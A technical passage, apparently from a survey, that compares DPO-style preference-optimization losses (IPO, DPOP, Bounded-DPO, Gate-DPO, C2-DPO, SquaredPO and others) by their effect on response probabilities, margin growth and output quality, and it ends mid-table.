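A finite target can leave a pair misranked when the reference model strongly favours the rejected response. Chen and colleagues prove that if the reference model gives the rejected response a log-probability more than 1/(2β) nats above the chosen one's, a model with zero IPO loss still ranks the pair wrongly. Zero loss means that the gap has moved by exactly 1/(2β) nats in favour of the chosen response, which isn't enough to close it. At β = 0.1 the shift is 5 nats, so a chosen response that starts 20 nats behind ends 15 nats behind.

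Correcting that pair would require β below 0.025, which raises the target above 20 nats for every pair, including those the reference model already ranks correctly. Chen and colleagues suggest setting a separate target for each pair based on the reference model's gap. If the aim were a final gap of 5 nats for every pair, the pair that starts 20 nats behind would have to gain 25, but a pair that starts 20 nats ahead would have to lose 15, so training would weaken a correct preference. Raising the target only for wrongly ranked pairs avoids this, but it moves the model furthest from its reference on those pairs.

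Such pairs are common. Chen and colleagues tested 14 open models on the HH-RLHF test set, and each gave the chosen response the higher total probability in only 45.5% to 46.7% of pairs. Length explains part of this, since the range rose to 49.5% to 52.9% when they averaged log-probabilities per token. They do not recommend this ranking accuracy as a measure of model quality.

With unanimous labels, DPO would eventually correct such rankings, but a short run may end before it does. Chen and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO on HH-RLHF and examined it at its lowest validation loss, which most of their Pythia runs reached after one epoch. By then, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model had ranked wrongly. IPO therefore lacks an advantage that DPO has in theory but showed little of in this run.

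### Shared weights can move a capped pair

All the best margins above are calculated as if each pair's margin could change independently of the others. In a real model, the margins all depend on the same weights, so gradients from other pairs can push a pair's margin past its cap.

The table shows where training from w = 0 ends under each loss, for a model with one weight w and two pairs. The easy pair has a margin of 3w and the hard pair a margin of 0.5w.

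| Loss | Best margin for a pair on its own | Easy pair | Hard pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | No finite value | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |
| Hinge, threshold 1 | 1 or more | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 0.48 |
| IPO at β = 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.09 |

Under the hinge loss, the easy pair's own gradient stops at w = 1/3, when its margin is 1. The hard pair's gradient keeps raising w until that pair also reaches the threshold at w = 2, where the easy pair's margin is 6. At β = 0.1 this is a gap of 60 nats, six times the nominal cap. IPO holds the easy pair close to its target by pulling w back before the hard pair has gained much. A loss that pulls back therefore limits the largest margins more reliably than a cap, but the model learns less from the hard pairs.

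## Losses that protect the probability of the chosen response

IPO, the hinge loss and label smoothing limit the gap between two responses, but none depends on how likely either response is by itself. Let a be the change in the chosen response's log-probability since the start of training, and b the change in the rejected response's, so h = a − b. Model A from the first section has a = 3 and b = −7, and model B has a = −5 and b = −15. Both have h = 10, so a loss can favour model A only if it depends on a or b separately.

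The earlier gradient formula shows how large a correction has to be. Suppose a training step pushes the chosen log-probability up with weight w_c and the rejected one down with weight w_r. The chosen log-probability then changes in proportion to

w_c · ‖g_c‖² − w_r · (g_c · g_r),

where g_c and g_r are the gradients of the two log-probabilities. DPO uses equal weights. In the example with g_c = (1, 0) and g_r = (3, 1), the chosen response gains probability only if the push ratio w_r/w_c is below 1/3. Most of the remedies lower this ratio, and they differ in when and by how much.

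### Adding a term for the chosen response

The simplest remedy adds the loss of supervised fine-tuning on the chosen response:

loss = log(1 + e^(−βh)) − α · log π(y_c|x).

*Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) traces this supervised term to Pang and colleagues and two other groups, all in 2024. The term adds α to the weight on the chosen response, so the push ratio is βσ(−m) / (βσ(−m) + α). At the start of training, with β = 0.1, the ratio is 0.83 for α = 0.01, 0.33 for α = 0.1 and 0.05 for α = 1. As the margin grows, σ(−m) shrinks while α stays fixed, so even a weak supervised term eventually outweighs the preference term. With α = 0.01, the ratio falls to 0.06 at a margin of 5.

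Cho and colleagues object that the supervised term is hard to tune. With β = 0.1 and α = 1, it pushes on the chosen response at least ten times as hard as DPO does, which can move the model far from its reference and encourage overfitting. They plotted the loss for a pair with reference probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1. It looked like DPO's loss for α = 0.01 and 0.1, favoured a high probability for the chosen response for α = 1, and became extreme for α = 10. These values assume that the term sums over tokens. Averaging over a 200-token response divides the push by 200, so α = 1 then gives a push ratio of 0.91 at the start of training.

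The term raises the chosen response's probability. It did so in the refusal experiment described earlier, but filtering the data by CHES score improved refusal rates more.

The supervised term does not contain b, so it puts no limit on the rejected response. The slope of the full loss with respect to b is

βσ(−β(a − b)),

which is positive for every finite b, so a lower b always reduces the loss. If the chosen response stays exactly at its reference probability, a is zero and the preference part of the loss is log(1 + e^(βb)). At β = 0.1 this is 0.693 for b = 0, 0.313 for b = −10 and 0.0067 for b = −50. The chosen response can hold its probability while the rejected one falls without limit.

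The supervised term can speed up the growth of the margin. If a and b were free parameters under gradient flow, the supervised term would raise a at a constant rate until the chosen response's probability approached 1, whereas DPO alone would increase the margin only logarithmically with time.

#### A penalty below the reference probability

Pal and colleagues (2024) added a penalty that applies only when the chosen response becomes less likely than under the reference model. Their loss, DPO-Positive or DPOP, is

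loss = −log σ(β · [h − λ · max(0, −a)]).

When a is zero or positive, this is the DPO loss. When a is negative, the bracket equals (1 + λ)a − b, and the push ratio falls to 1/(1 + λ). In the two-gradient example, λ has to exceed 2 for the probability of the chosen response to rise instead of fall. With λ = 5 and β = 0.1, the loss is 0.313 for model A and 1.70 for model B, so DPOP favours model A.

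However, the penalty is inside the sigmoid, so a further fall in the rejected response's probability can cancel it. For a model with a = −5 and b = −40, the bracket is −30 + 40 = 10, the same as for model A. Cho and colleagues point out that DPOP still reaches its lowest loss whenever the rejected response has zero probability and the chosen one has any positive probability. No finite margin therefore minimizes the DPOP loss, and the loss sets no minimum for the chosen response's probability.

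Cho and colleagues also object that the penalty becomes substantial only when the chosen response's probability is close to zero. This objection matters less for long responses. If every token in a 200-token response becomes about 10% less likely, the response's log-probability falls by about 20 nats, and the penalty at λ = 5 and β = 0.1 is about 10.

### Weakening the push on the rejected response

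DPO-Shift multiplies the rejected response's term by a factor f between 0 and 1:

loss = −log σ(β · [a − f · b]).

With a push ratio of f, the first training step changes the chosen log-probability and the gap by extra amounts, relative to DPO, that are proportional to (1 − f)(g_c · g_r) and (1 − f)(g_c · g_r − ‖g_r‖²) respectively. If the gradients g_c and g_r point in similar directions and g_r is long, the chosen log-probability ends up higher than under DPO and the gap grows more slowly.

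*DPO-Shift* reports that, for a fine-tuned Llama 3-8B on the UltraFeedback test set, the quantity for the chosen response was positive for 71.4% of pairs and the quantity for the gap was negative for 81.7%. The paper recommends either keeping f close to 1, so that the gap shrinks only slightly, or changing f linearly between a minimum and 1 during training. But a value close to 1 gives the chosen response little protection. With f = 0.95, a fall of 5.3 nats in the rejected response's log-probability offsets a fall of 5 nats in the chosen response's.

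When the probability of the chosen response is below its reference value, DPOP is the same as DPO-Shift with f = 1/(1 + λ) and β multiplied by 1 + λ. A λ of 5 corresponds to f = 0.17, which gives a much stronger correction than the recommended values of f. DPO-Shift has no finite best margin either, because lowering b always reduces its loss.

#### What Bounded-DPO bounds

Bounded-DPO, which Cho and colleagues propose, replaces the rejected response's probability in the loss with a mixture of the trained and reference models' probabilities, λπ + (1 − λ)π_ref. In terms of a and b,

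loss = −log σ(β · [a − log(λe^b + 1 − λ)]).

As b falls, the logarithm approaches its lower bound of log(1 − λ). With λ = 0.5, suppressing the rejected response can therefore add at most 0.69 nats to the bracket. Any further reduction in the loss has to come from raising the probability of the chosen response. The push ratio is 0.5 at the start, 0.27 after the log-probability of the rejected response has fallen by 1 nat, and 0.007 after it has fallen by 5.

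If the dataset has a single pair and the loss never rises during training, the chosen response always keeps more than a fraction 1 − λ of its reference probability. The bracket starts at zero and never becomes negative, so a is always at least log(λe^b + 1 − λ), which is greater than log(1 − λ). With many pairs, the average loss can fall while the loss on one pair rises, so this bound is not guaranteed for every pair.

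Bounded-DPO limits the rejected response's influence on the loss, but not the gap h. The slope with respect to b shrinks quickly but stays positive, so the best solution still gives the rejected response zero probability, which makes h infinite. Cho and colleagues prove that the best solution for a single pair also gives the chosen response a probability of 1. This excludes the DPO solutions in which the model almost never writes the chosen response, but the optimal model now always writes it, regardless of the reference model and β.

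Cho and colleagues report that Bounded-DPO outperforms DPO, DPOP and DPO with a supervised term. One of their arguments for it, that DPO's updates become unbounded as the rejected response's probability approaches zero, does not carry over to language models. They base this argument on the factor 1/π(y_r|x) in the slope of DPO's loss with respect to that probability, but training adjusts a language model's logits, and the slope of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit never exceeds 1.

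#### Gating by the rejected response's probability

Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, weaken the push only for rejected responses that are already unlikely. Their loss, Gate-DPO, is

loss = −log σ(β · [a − g · b]), with g = σ(50 · (s − τ)).

Here s summarizes the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens of the rejected response. The sequence version uses their geometric mean with τ = 0.10, and the token version uses their 10th percentile with τ = 0.005. Training treats g as a constant when computing the gradient, so the push ratio is g.

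The gate depends on the current probability of the rejected response, not on how much that probability has changed. A 200-token response with a log-probability of −115 has a geometric mean of 0.56 per token, so the sequence gate is fully open. The gate would be half closed only at a log-probability of about −460. In models A and B, the rejected response is far from that point, so Gate-DPO would treat both exactly as DPO does.

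The gate also never closes completely, and its lowest value is 0.7% in the sequence version and 44% in the token version. The rejected response's log-probability can still fall without limit, but it has to fall about 1/g times as far to add the same amount to the margin. Mouiche and Bahi explain that this delays when the gradient vanishes, so the chosen response receives a stronger gradient for longer. For Pythia-410M on HH-RLHF, the average gradient factor βσ(−m) fell by 43.5% over the first 4,500 examples under DPO and by 24.8% with the sequence gate.

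The paper's main comparison used Pythia-410M, trained on 5,000 pairs from HH-RLHF. The table shows average changes in log-probability, in nats, relative to the model before preference training. Cal-DPO is a variant with fixed targets for both responses.

| Method | Chosen | Rejected | Gap h | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.9 | −26.4 | 14.5 | −27.6 |
| DPO-Shift | −10.6 | −25.4 | 14.8 | −25.1 |
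| IPO | −1.0 | −9.4 | 8.5 | −7.8 |
| Cal-DPO | +1.0 | −6.7 | 7.8 | −3.0 |
| Gate-DPO, sequence | +1.2 | −7.3 | 8.5 | −1.4 |
| Gate-DPO, token | +1.3 | −7.6 | 8.9 | −3.9 |

Gate-DPO kept the log-probability of the chosen responses about 13 nats higher than DPO did, but it also widened the gap between chosen and rejected responses much less, which could account for part of the difference. IPO is a better comparison for the sequence gate because the two reached the same gap. The gate kept the log-probability of the chosen responses 2.1 nats higher than IPO did, and that of unrelated responses 6.4 nats higher. DPO-Shift hardly differed from DPO.

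Gate-DPO raised the probability of chosen responses in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets. Under DPO, the average change in their log-probability ranged from −11.9 to +1.1 nats. This change was close to zero for LLaMA-7B on HH-RLHF, so some models have little displacement to correct.

Evidence on response quality is limited. Mouiche and Bahi had GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 compare gated and ungated models on 30 prompts. The gated model won more often in all 32 comparisons, with win rates from 52.0% to 68.7%. With 30 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, and the comparisons are not independent because they share prompts and models.

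*ACPO* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar coefficient for models that process both images and text. The coefficient on the rejected term is 1 until the margin reaches a target proportional to the combined length of the two responses. It then shrinks, and it reaches zero if the chosen response's implicit reward alone exceeds the target. The loss still pushes up the probability of the chosen response, so the margin can grow past the target. Huang, Zhang and colleagues argue that displacement is especially harmful in these models because probability moves from descriptions of the image to phrases that are merely common in text. They trained on about 320,000 private preference pairs and report that the chosen responses' rewards stopped falling.

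### Constraining the two probabilities together

Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C2-DPO*, base their remedy on a second derivation of the DPO loss. They change the RLHF objective so that the KL penalty covers only the set S of responses that appear in the dataset for a prompt:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · Σ_{y in S} π(y|x) · log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)].

At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another cannot improve the objective, so the derivatives for all responses with positive probability are equal. The derivative is r_c − β(a + 1) for the chosen response and r_r − β(b + 1) for the rejected one. Setting them equal gives r_c − r_r = β(a − b). Substituting this difference into the Bradley–Terry model gives the DPO loss, so the loss is the same whether the penalty covers all responses or only those in the dataset.

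The two objectives have different optima, however. No penalty applies to a response outside the dataset, so its derivative is just its reward. Let r̂ be the highest reward among these responses. If some probability goes to the response with this reward, then r_c − β(a + 1) = r̂, or

a = (r_c − r̂)/β − 1.

If at least one response outside the dataset is as good as the chosen one, a is −1 or lower, and the chosen response loses at least 63% of its probability. The same holds for the rejected response. The condition is likely to hold because the dataset usually has only two responses for each prompt.

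Ordinary RLHF can also lower the probabilities of both dataset responses when better responses exist. Suppose the rejected response, the chosen response and a third response have rewards of 0, 1 and 5 and are equally likely under the reference model. With β = 1, the RLHF optimum makes the chosen response about 19 times less likely. Asadi and colleagues conclude that ordinary RLHF is not susceptible to this effect, which is true when all responses have equal rewards. RLHF then leaves the model unchanged, while the restricted objective cuts the probability of both dataset responses to 37% of its original value.

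The derivation also doesn't establish that DPO training approaches the restricted optimum, since both objectives lead to the same loss. In the DPO runs that Asadi and colleagues report for Zephyr-7B, a larger β led to a smaller KL divergence on the model's own responses, so DPO did restrain the model outside the dataset.

Their remedy, constrained controlled DPO (C2-DPO), requires φ(π(y_c|x)) + φ(π(y_r|x)) to keep its value under the reference model, where φ is a monotonic function. One probability can then fall only if the other rises. If φ is the logarithm, the constraint is a + b = 0. In practice they add it as a penalty:

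loss = log(1 + e^(−βh)) + λ(a + b)².

This is the reward-centering formula applied to DPO's implicit rewards, so it changes the probabilities of the responses as well as the level of their scores.

When a + b is negative, the penalty pushes both log-probabilities up by the same amount, 2λ|a + b|. For model B with λ = 0.001 and β = 0.1, this amount is 0.04, while DPO pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down by 0.027. The net push is therefore 0.067 upwards for the chosen response and 0.013 upwards for the rejected one.

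The penalty is zero for any gap as long as a = −b, so it does not favour any particular gap. The gap stops growing only because a probability cannot exceed 1. A chosen response that starts at a log-probability of −120 nats can gain at most 120, which allows a gap of about 240 nats, or a margin of 24 at β = 0.1. The drawback is that the chosen response must gain a nat for every nat the rejected one loses, which pushes the model towards the exact texts in the dataset. Asadi and colleagues tested three models with up to 13 billion parameters on two datasets, and report higher MT-Bench scores than with DPO.

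### Replacing the KL divergence

The KL divergence belongs to a family called f-divergences, which have the form Σ π_ref(y|x) · f(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) with f(1) = 0. For the KL divergence, f(t) = t log t. If one replaces the KL penalty in RLHF with another member of the family and repeats DPO's derivation, the loss becomes

loss = −log σ(β · f′(t_c) − β · f′(t_r)),

where t_c and t_r are the two responses' probabilities divided by their reference probabilities. For the KL divergence, f′(t) = log t + 1. The 1 cancels, which leaves DPO.

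Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) give two conditions on f in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*. The first, which is enough for the derivation to work, is that f′(t) goes to minus infinity as t approaches zero. The penalty then falls so steeply as a response's probability rises from zero that the optimum gives every response some probability. Earlier work also required f to be convex, which they show is unnecessary.

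To resist displacement, f has to have its minimum at t = 1 or above. The argument again uses a penalty that covers only the responses in the dataset:

1. Suppose f is lowest at t = c, where c is at most 1, and some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward as the chosen one.
2. Suppose the optimum gave the chosen response more than c times its reference probability.
3. Moving the excess to the outside response would not lower the average reward. It would reduce the penalty on the chosen response and add no penalty elsewhere.
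4. This would improve the objective, so the optimum cannot give the chosen response more than c times its reference probability.

For the KL divergence, c = 1/e ≈ 0.37, the factor Asadi and colleagues found. For χPO, an earlier method that adds a chi-squared term to the KL divergence, c ≈ 0.57. A function with c = 1 does not force a loss of probability when the rewards are equal. In this argument, the chosen response still can't rise above its reference probability, and it falls if a better response exists outside the dataset. Pipano and colleagues prove that their condition is necessary but leave open whether it is sufficient.

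#### SquaredPO

Their example is f(t) = ½(log t)², which is not convex and has its minimum at t = 1. It gives the SquaredPO loss:

loss = −log σ(β · [a · e^(−a) − b · e^(−b)]).

Pipano and colleagues describe this as DPO with a β that adapts to each response. When the chosen response loses probability, its effective β rises and strengthens the regularization. But the effective β of the rejected response rises in the same way. The push ratio is

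(1 − b)e^(−b) / [(1 − a)e^(−a)],

which exceeds 1 whenever b is below a and a is below 1. With a = −1 and b = −2 it is 4.1, so SquaredPO pushes the rejected response harder relative to the chosen one than DPO does.

A more likely reason for SquaredPO's milder displacement is that its loss becomes small after a much smaller change in the model. At β = 0.01, with the chosen response at its reference probability, the number inside the sigmoid reaches 5 when the rejected response's log-probability has fallen by 4.7 nats, compared with 500 nats under DPO. No finite margin minimizes the SquaredPO loss either, but if b is a free parameter under gradient flow, the fall in the rejected response's log-probability eventually grows only about as fast as log log t.

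Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 93,000 pairs of summaries from the TL;DR dataset for four epochs, with β = 0.01 for every method. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each trained model's summaries to those of the starting model.

| Epochs | SquaredPO | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.2% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 48.9% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 48.3% | 34.7% |

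SquaredPO avoided DPO's decline, but it was never much better than the starting model. It may therefore have been stable because it changed the model so little. A DPO run with a larger β would help show whether the stability comes from the shape of the loss or only from keeping the model close to its starting point. After one epoch, the three methods had nearly equal scores on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench.

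Chosen responses still lost probability under SquaredPO, though less than under DPO. Of the chosen responses that became less likely in the first epoch, 99.6% continued to lose probability in each of the next three epochs under DPO, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. For Qwen2-0.5B on UltraFeedback, the shares were 35.6% under DPO and 1.6% under SquaredPO.

### Testing small changes to the model directly

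*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes ComPO, a method that avoids a differentiable loss on pairs whose two responses have similar likelihoods under the model. ComPO makes small random changes to the model's output layer, checks whether each change makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, and combines the yes-or-no results into an update direction. A change that lowers both probabilities fails the check even if it widens the gap. ComPO can therefore still learn from pairs that a CHES filter might discard, but it needs many extra evaluations of the model. It sets no finite best margin, because a change that raises the chosen response's probability and lowers the rejected one's always passes. An online version uses the model's own responses to estimate the KL divergence and adjusts the step size based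 on that estimate.

### Fixing both the gap and the level

A loss can fix both log-probabilities by giving each one a target. Cal-DPO, which Xiao and colleagues introduced in 2024, does this by adding two squared terms to the DPO loss. In the form that Mouiche and Bahi use,

loss = log(1 + e^(−βh)) + (a − 1/(2β))² + (b + 1/(2β))².

At β = 0.1, the loss is lowest very close to a = 5 and b = −5, which gives a gap of 10 nats and a margin of 1. Combining C2-DPO's penalty with label smoothing gives a similar result. Smoothing with ε = 0.1 sets the best gap to 22 nats, and the penalty sets a + b to zero, so the chosen response gains 11 nats and the rejected one loses 11.

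The table shows how much each loss changes from the start of training to models A and B, at β = 0.1. A positive number means that training would have had to increase the loss to reach that model. The last column assumes that all labels agree.

| Loss | Model A | Model B | Best gap h |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −0.38 | −0.38 | No finite value |
| Supervised term, α = 1 | −3.38 | +4.62 | No finite value |
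| DPOP, λ = 5 | −0.38 | +1.01 | No finite value |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.8 | −0.34 | −0.29 | No finite value |
| Bounded-DPO, λ = 0.5 | −0.17 | +0.24 | No finite value |
| C2-DPO, λ = 0.001 | −0.36 | +0.02 | About 240 nats |
| SquaredPO | −0.69 | −0.69 | No finite value |
| Cal-DPO | −42.4 | +149.6 | About 10 nats |

Cal-DPO uses the same targets for every pair, so, like IPO, it has difficulty with pairs that the reference model ranks wrongly. If the chosen response's log-probability starts 20 nats below the rejected one's, it would still be 10 nats below when both responses reach their targets.

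## Whether continued margin growth makes models worse

The logistic loss has no finite best margin, but this fact alone doesn't show that training on it damages a language model. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. The data are separable, so the model can keep widening the gap on every training pair.
2. Training lasts long enough for the small gradients at large margins to matter.
3. The growth changes the text that the model generates, not only the odds between two training responses.
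4. The change makes the text worse.

### Whether models separate their training pairs

A model with billions of parameters can probably learn to rank 100,000 pairs as labelled, but an ordinary training run may end before it does. Chen and colleagues tracked 1,000 training pairs while training Pythia-2.8B with DPO on HH-RLHF. The margin grew steadily on most pairs, but the trained model misranked some pairs that the reference model had ranked correctly. On those pairs, h was negative, so the model had moved against the label.

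Even a few wrong labels can limit how large the gap grows. In *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026) flipped a share of the labels and then ran DPO at β = 0.1. The table compares the final gap, in nats, with the best gap for a single pair with conflicting labels. The third column shows the best gap multiplied by 4.4, a factor Xu and colleagues fitted to the run with clean labels.

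| Labels flipped | Best gap for a single pair | Best gap × 4.4 | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No finite value | No finite value | 1,041 |
| 5% | 29 | 130 | 114 |
| 10% | 22 | 97 | 97 |
| 20% | 14 | 61 | 64 |

The factor is supposed to describe how quickly margins grow when many pairs share parameters. That speed doesn't change where the gradient is zero, so the match in the last two columns is a useful empirical fit but doesn't confirm the theory. If each pair kept one fixed label, a model that memorized the flipped labels would still have separated the data, and its gaps could have kept growing. Given the drop from 1,041 to 114 nats, this model evidently had not memorized them by the end of the run.

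The error rate in human preference labels is probably much higher than 5%, since the InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another only 73% of the time. Separation is more plausible for maths problems with checkable answers, or for pairs like OLMo 3's, where one response comes from a strong model and the other from a weak one.

Training can still make a model worse when the data can't be separated. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three responses and two conflicting labels, one for A over B and one for B over A. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability, the loss is lowest whenever the trained model does too. This is true of a model with probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and also of one with 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98, which nearly always writes the third response. The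 best gap between A and B is finite, at zero, but both models have the same loss.

### Whether training lasts long enough

Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of summaries from the TL;DR dataset. They trained for one epoch with DPO, IPO and the hinge loss of SLiC, using seven values of β for each. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. In the runs that allowed the largest KL divergence, quality peaked after about a quarter of the epoch, then fell while the divergence kept rising.

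A quarter of the epoch is about 180 steps at their batch size of 128. The learning rate was still warming up for the first 150 of those steps, and no pair had been repeated. The decline therefore began too early to be caused by small gradients at large margins. At β = 0.01, for example, a gap of 50 nats gives a margin of only 0.5, where the logistic gradient is still three quarters of its initial size. IPO and the hinge loss would also keep widening the gap at that point, because in the form that Rafailov and colleagues used, both stop at 1/β, or 100 nats. With so small a β, whether a loss has a finite best margin hardly matters early in training.

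Longer runs reach very large gaps. In a 2,000-step run by Xu and colleagues, the gap reached 1,540 nats under DPO but hovered around its target of 5 under IPO. On six further models, DPO's final gaps ranged from 204 to 629 nats. At β = 0.1, a gap of 1,540 nats is a margin of 154, which a single margin under gradient flow would need a training time of about 10⁶⁹ to reach. The tiny gradients of well-separated pairs therefore can't explain this growth, which Xu and colleagues describe as logarithmic. More likely causes are the nearly constant step size of Adam, the optimizer they used, and the larger gradients of harder pairs that share the same weights.

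Ordinary runs seem to stop far from DPO's optimum. One run by Chen and colleagues suggests this, since it had corrected fewer than 10% of the reference model's wrong rankings at its lowest validation loss. They also prove that if the chosen response starts c nats behind the rejected one, DPO makes it the more likely response exactly when the loss on that pair falls to log(1 + e^(−βc)). At β = 0.1, this threshold is 0.127 for a pair that starts 20 nats behind and 0.0025 for one that starts 60 nats behind. DPO can therefore lower its average loss considerably by widening margins on pairs that were already ranked correctly, and it mostly did this in their runs.

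They then compared released models with the exact optimum. For Zephyr-7B-DPO, the optimum would make the chosen response more likely than the rejected one in 99% of AlpacaFarm validation pairs (the median over several values of β). The actual model did so in 42%. This gap overstates the effect of stopping early, because the 99% figure is for a perfect fit to the validation pairs, and the model never trained on them.

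Recent recipes also limit how often a model trains on the same pair. Ministral 3 and Apertus 1.5 use online DPO, which doesn't train again on a pair that the model has already separated, although margins can still grow through features that many pairs share. The 1,540-nat run is therefore a poor guide to these recipes.

### Whether larger gaps change the generated text

A growing gap does not necessarily affect what a model writes. As shown earlier, h can become infinite while the KL divergence from the reference model stays close to zero. The effect on generated text depends on how much the update also changes the probabilities of other responses.

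Two results suggest that once a margin is large, its size is only weakly related to the quality of the text. Xu and colleagues added label smoothing to SimPO. As they raised the smoothing rate ε from 0.01 to 0.2, the final margin fell from 1,605 to 341, but downstream accuracy stayed between 49% and 52%. On AIME, a mathematics competition, the correlation between margin and accuracy was only about 0.13. The second result is weak evidence because the models solved only about 12% of the problems, which left little variation to explain.

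There is also evidence that updates spread beyond the training pairs. In the summarization runs, the KL divergence rose almost throughout training under all three losses. Rafailov and colleagues also tested whether length predicts the implicit rewards of summaries that the models wrote for held-out prompts. Length explained more of the variation for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the larger ones, and more when the KL budget was small. They suggest that a model with limited capacity or a small KL budget relies more on simple features. A feature such as length is present in every response, so a model that learns it from the training pairs will also change what it writes elsewhere.

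One experiment used a small artificial task to test whether preference training moves probability to unseen responses. A recurrent network chose one of three actions at each step of a short sequence. It first learned to imitate three sequences and then trained on a single preference pair, with β at 0.01, 0.1 or 0.5. Under DPO, IPO and SLiC, much of the probability could move to sequences outside that pair. The results varied from run to run, and in some DPO runs the chosen sequence kept much of its probability.

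These experiments support the premise that preference training affects text beyond the training pairs. They don't isolate how much of this effect comes from widening the margin after the model has already learned the preference. The effect also occurred under IPO, whose loss is minimized at a finite margin.

### Whether the text gets worse

#### Quality and distance from the reference model

Rafailov and colleagues found a hump-shaped relation between quality and KL divergence for all three losses. As the model moved away from its reference, its win rate first rose and then fell. They fitted this relation with a formula from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*:

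R(d) = d · (u − v · log d), with d = √KL,

where R measures quality, and u and v are fitted constants. Setting the derivative u − v · log d − v to zero puts the peak at d = e^(u/v − 1). The formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL, but a quadratic curve in d did about as well. The data therefore support a peak more firmly than they support this particular formula.

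At the same β, the 1-billion-parameter model reached much higher divergences than the 6.9-billion-parameter model and got worse almost immediately, while the larger model was less prone to decline. The hump also appeared for DPO and SLiC with Gemma2-2B on HH-RLHF.

SLiC's hinge loss falls to zero once the margin reaches a set value, but its results were similar to DPO's. Gao and colleagues had studied overoptimization in language models trained against a separate reward model and in best-of-n sampling, which depends only on the order of the scores. Overoptimization can therefore occur even when the loss has a minimum.

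IPO did better than the other two losses. It reached lower KL divergences at the same β, and its 6.9-billion-parameter model showed little or no decline. This fits the idea that pulling large gaps back helps more than capping them. But it could also be that a given β restrains the model more in IPO than in DPO, in which case a larger β would give DPO the same benefit. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) supports this second explanation. It cites earlier experiments by Tang and colleagues and states that IPO and DPO generally reach a similar trade-off between KL divergence and performance.

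The usual training statistics don't show when quality begins to fall. For DPO and SLiC, Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relation between win rate and the share of pairs with a positive margin. For IPO, they found a weak relation that disappeared when they compared models of the same size. A drop in the chosen responses' log-probabilities wasn't a reliable warning either, because quality rose at first as the log-probabilities fell and declined only later.

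Chen and colleagues saw a similar turning point in a one-epoch DPO run with Pythia-2.8B. Early on, the model's win rate and the share of pairs in which it gave the chosen response the higher probability both rose. As the weights moved further from their starting point, that share kept rising but the win rate fell. The test loss was still falling, so stopping training at the lowest test loss would have been too late. Chen and colleagues speculate that widening margins far from the reference model can damage abilities learned in pretraining.

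#### Squared and logistic loss on summarization

Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, compared the logistic loss with a squared loss. They trained a T5 model with 770 million parameters on TL;DR, using each loss at β = 0.1, 0.5 and 1, and had Gemini 1.0 Ultra compare its summaries with those of the starting model. The logistic loss did best at β = 0.1, while the squared loss gave similar results at all three values, of which they report those for 0.5.

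Both losses improved the summaries at a similar rate at first. Quality then peaked at about 2,000 steps and collapsed with the logistic loss, but stayed stable with the squared loss. The same pattern appeared with the reference model removed from both losses. At the end of training with a reference model, the average gap was 73.2 nats for the logistic loss and 4.7 for the squared loss. Both losses lowered the probability of chosen and rejected responses, but the logistic loss lowered it far more.

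Agarwal and colleagues explain the result by curvature, which is how quickly a loss's slope changes. A strongly curved loss rises steeply on both sides of its minimum, so if the loss is nearly minimal, the margin is nearly right. Where a loss is almost flat, very different margins give almost the same loss. For example, the logistic losses at margins of 5 and 10 differ by less than 0.007.

They prove a version of this. If a model's average loss is within ε of the minimum and the curvature is at least c, the mean squared error of its margins is at most 2ε/c. From the final gaps, they estimated a curvature of 2 for the squared loss and 0.00066 for the logistic loss. With ε = 0.01, the bound allows a typical margin error of 0.1 under the squared loss and 5.5 under the logistic loss, or 0.2 and 55 nats at the values of β they used. They then extend the bound to the KL divergence from the best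 policy, provided the training data cover the responses that policy would generate.

The theorem assumes that the best policy has finite gaps, which is false for the logistic loss when all labels agree. It also doesn't predict that quality will rise for 2,000 steps and then collapse. The low curvature was measured at a gap of 73 nats, so it partly results from the growth it is meant to explain. The squared loss also doesn't keep its advantage in every setting. *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (2025) derives the same theoretical rates for logarithmic and squared losses in privacy-protected alignment.

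The experiment is still the clearest case in which a logistic loss kept widening margins and the text got much worse. But the model trained with that loss also ended much further from its reference model, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the loss's shape from the effect of that distance.

#### Newer comparisons

Pipano and colleagues found a similar decline when they ran DPO for more than one epoch. In direct comparisons, DPO's summaries were slightly but not significantly better than SquaredPO's after one epoch, and SquaredPO's were significantly better after two or more. SquaredPO also has no finite best margin, yet it remained stable over four epochs. This shows that a loss can lack a minimum without causing such a decline, at least if its gradient quickly becomes small when the model changes a lot.

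Xu and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that losses with a finite best margin are not generally better. They trained three models on UltraFeedback and tested them on IFEval, which checks objectively, without a judge model, whether a response follows instructions. Scores are percentages, averaged over five random seeds except in the last row.

| Method | Finite best margin | DeepSeek-R1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Ministral-3-8B |
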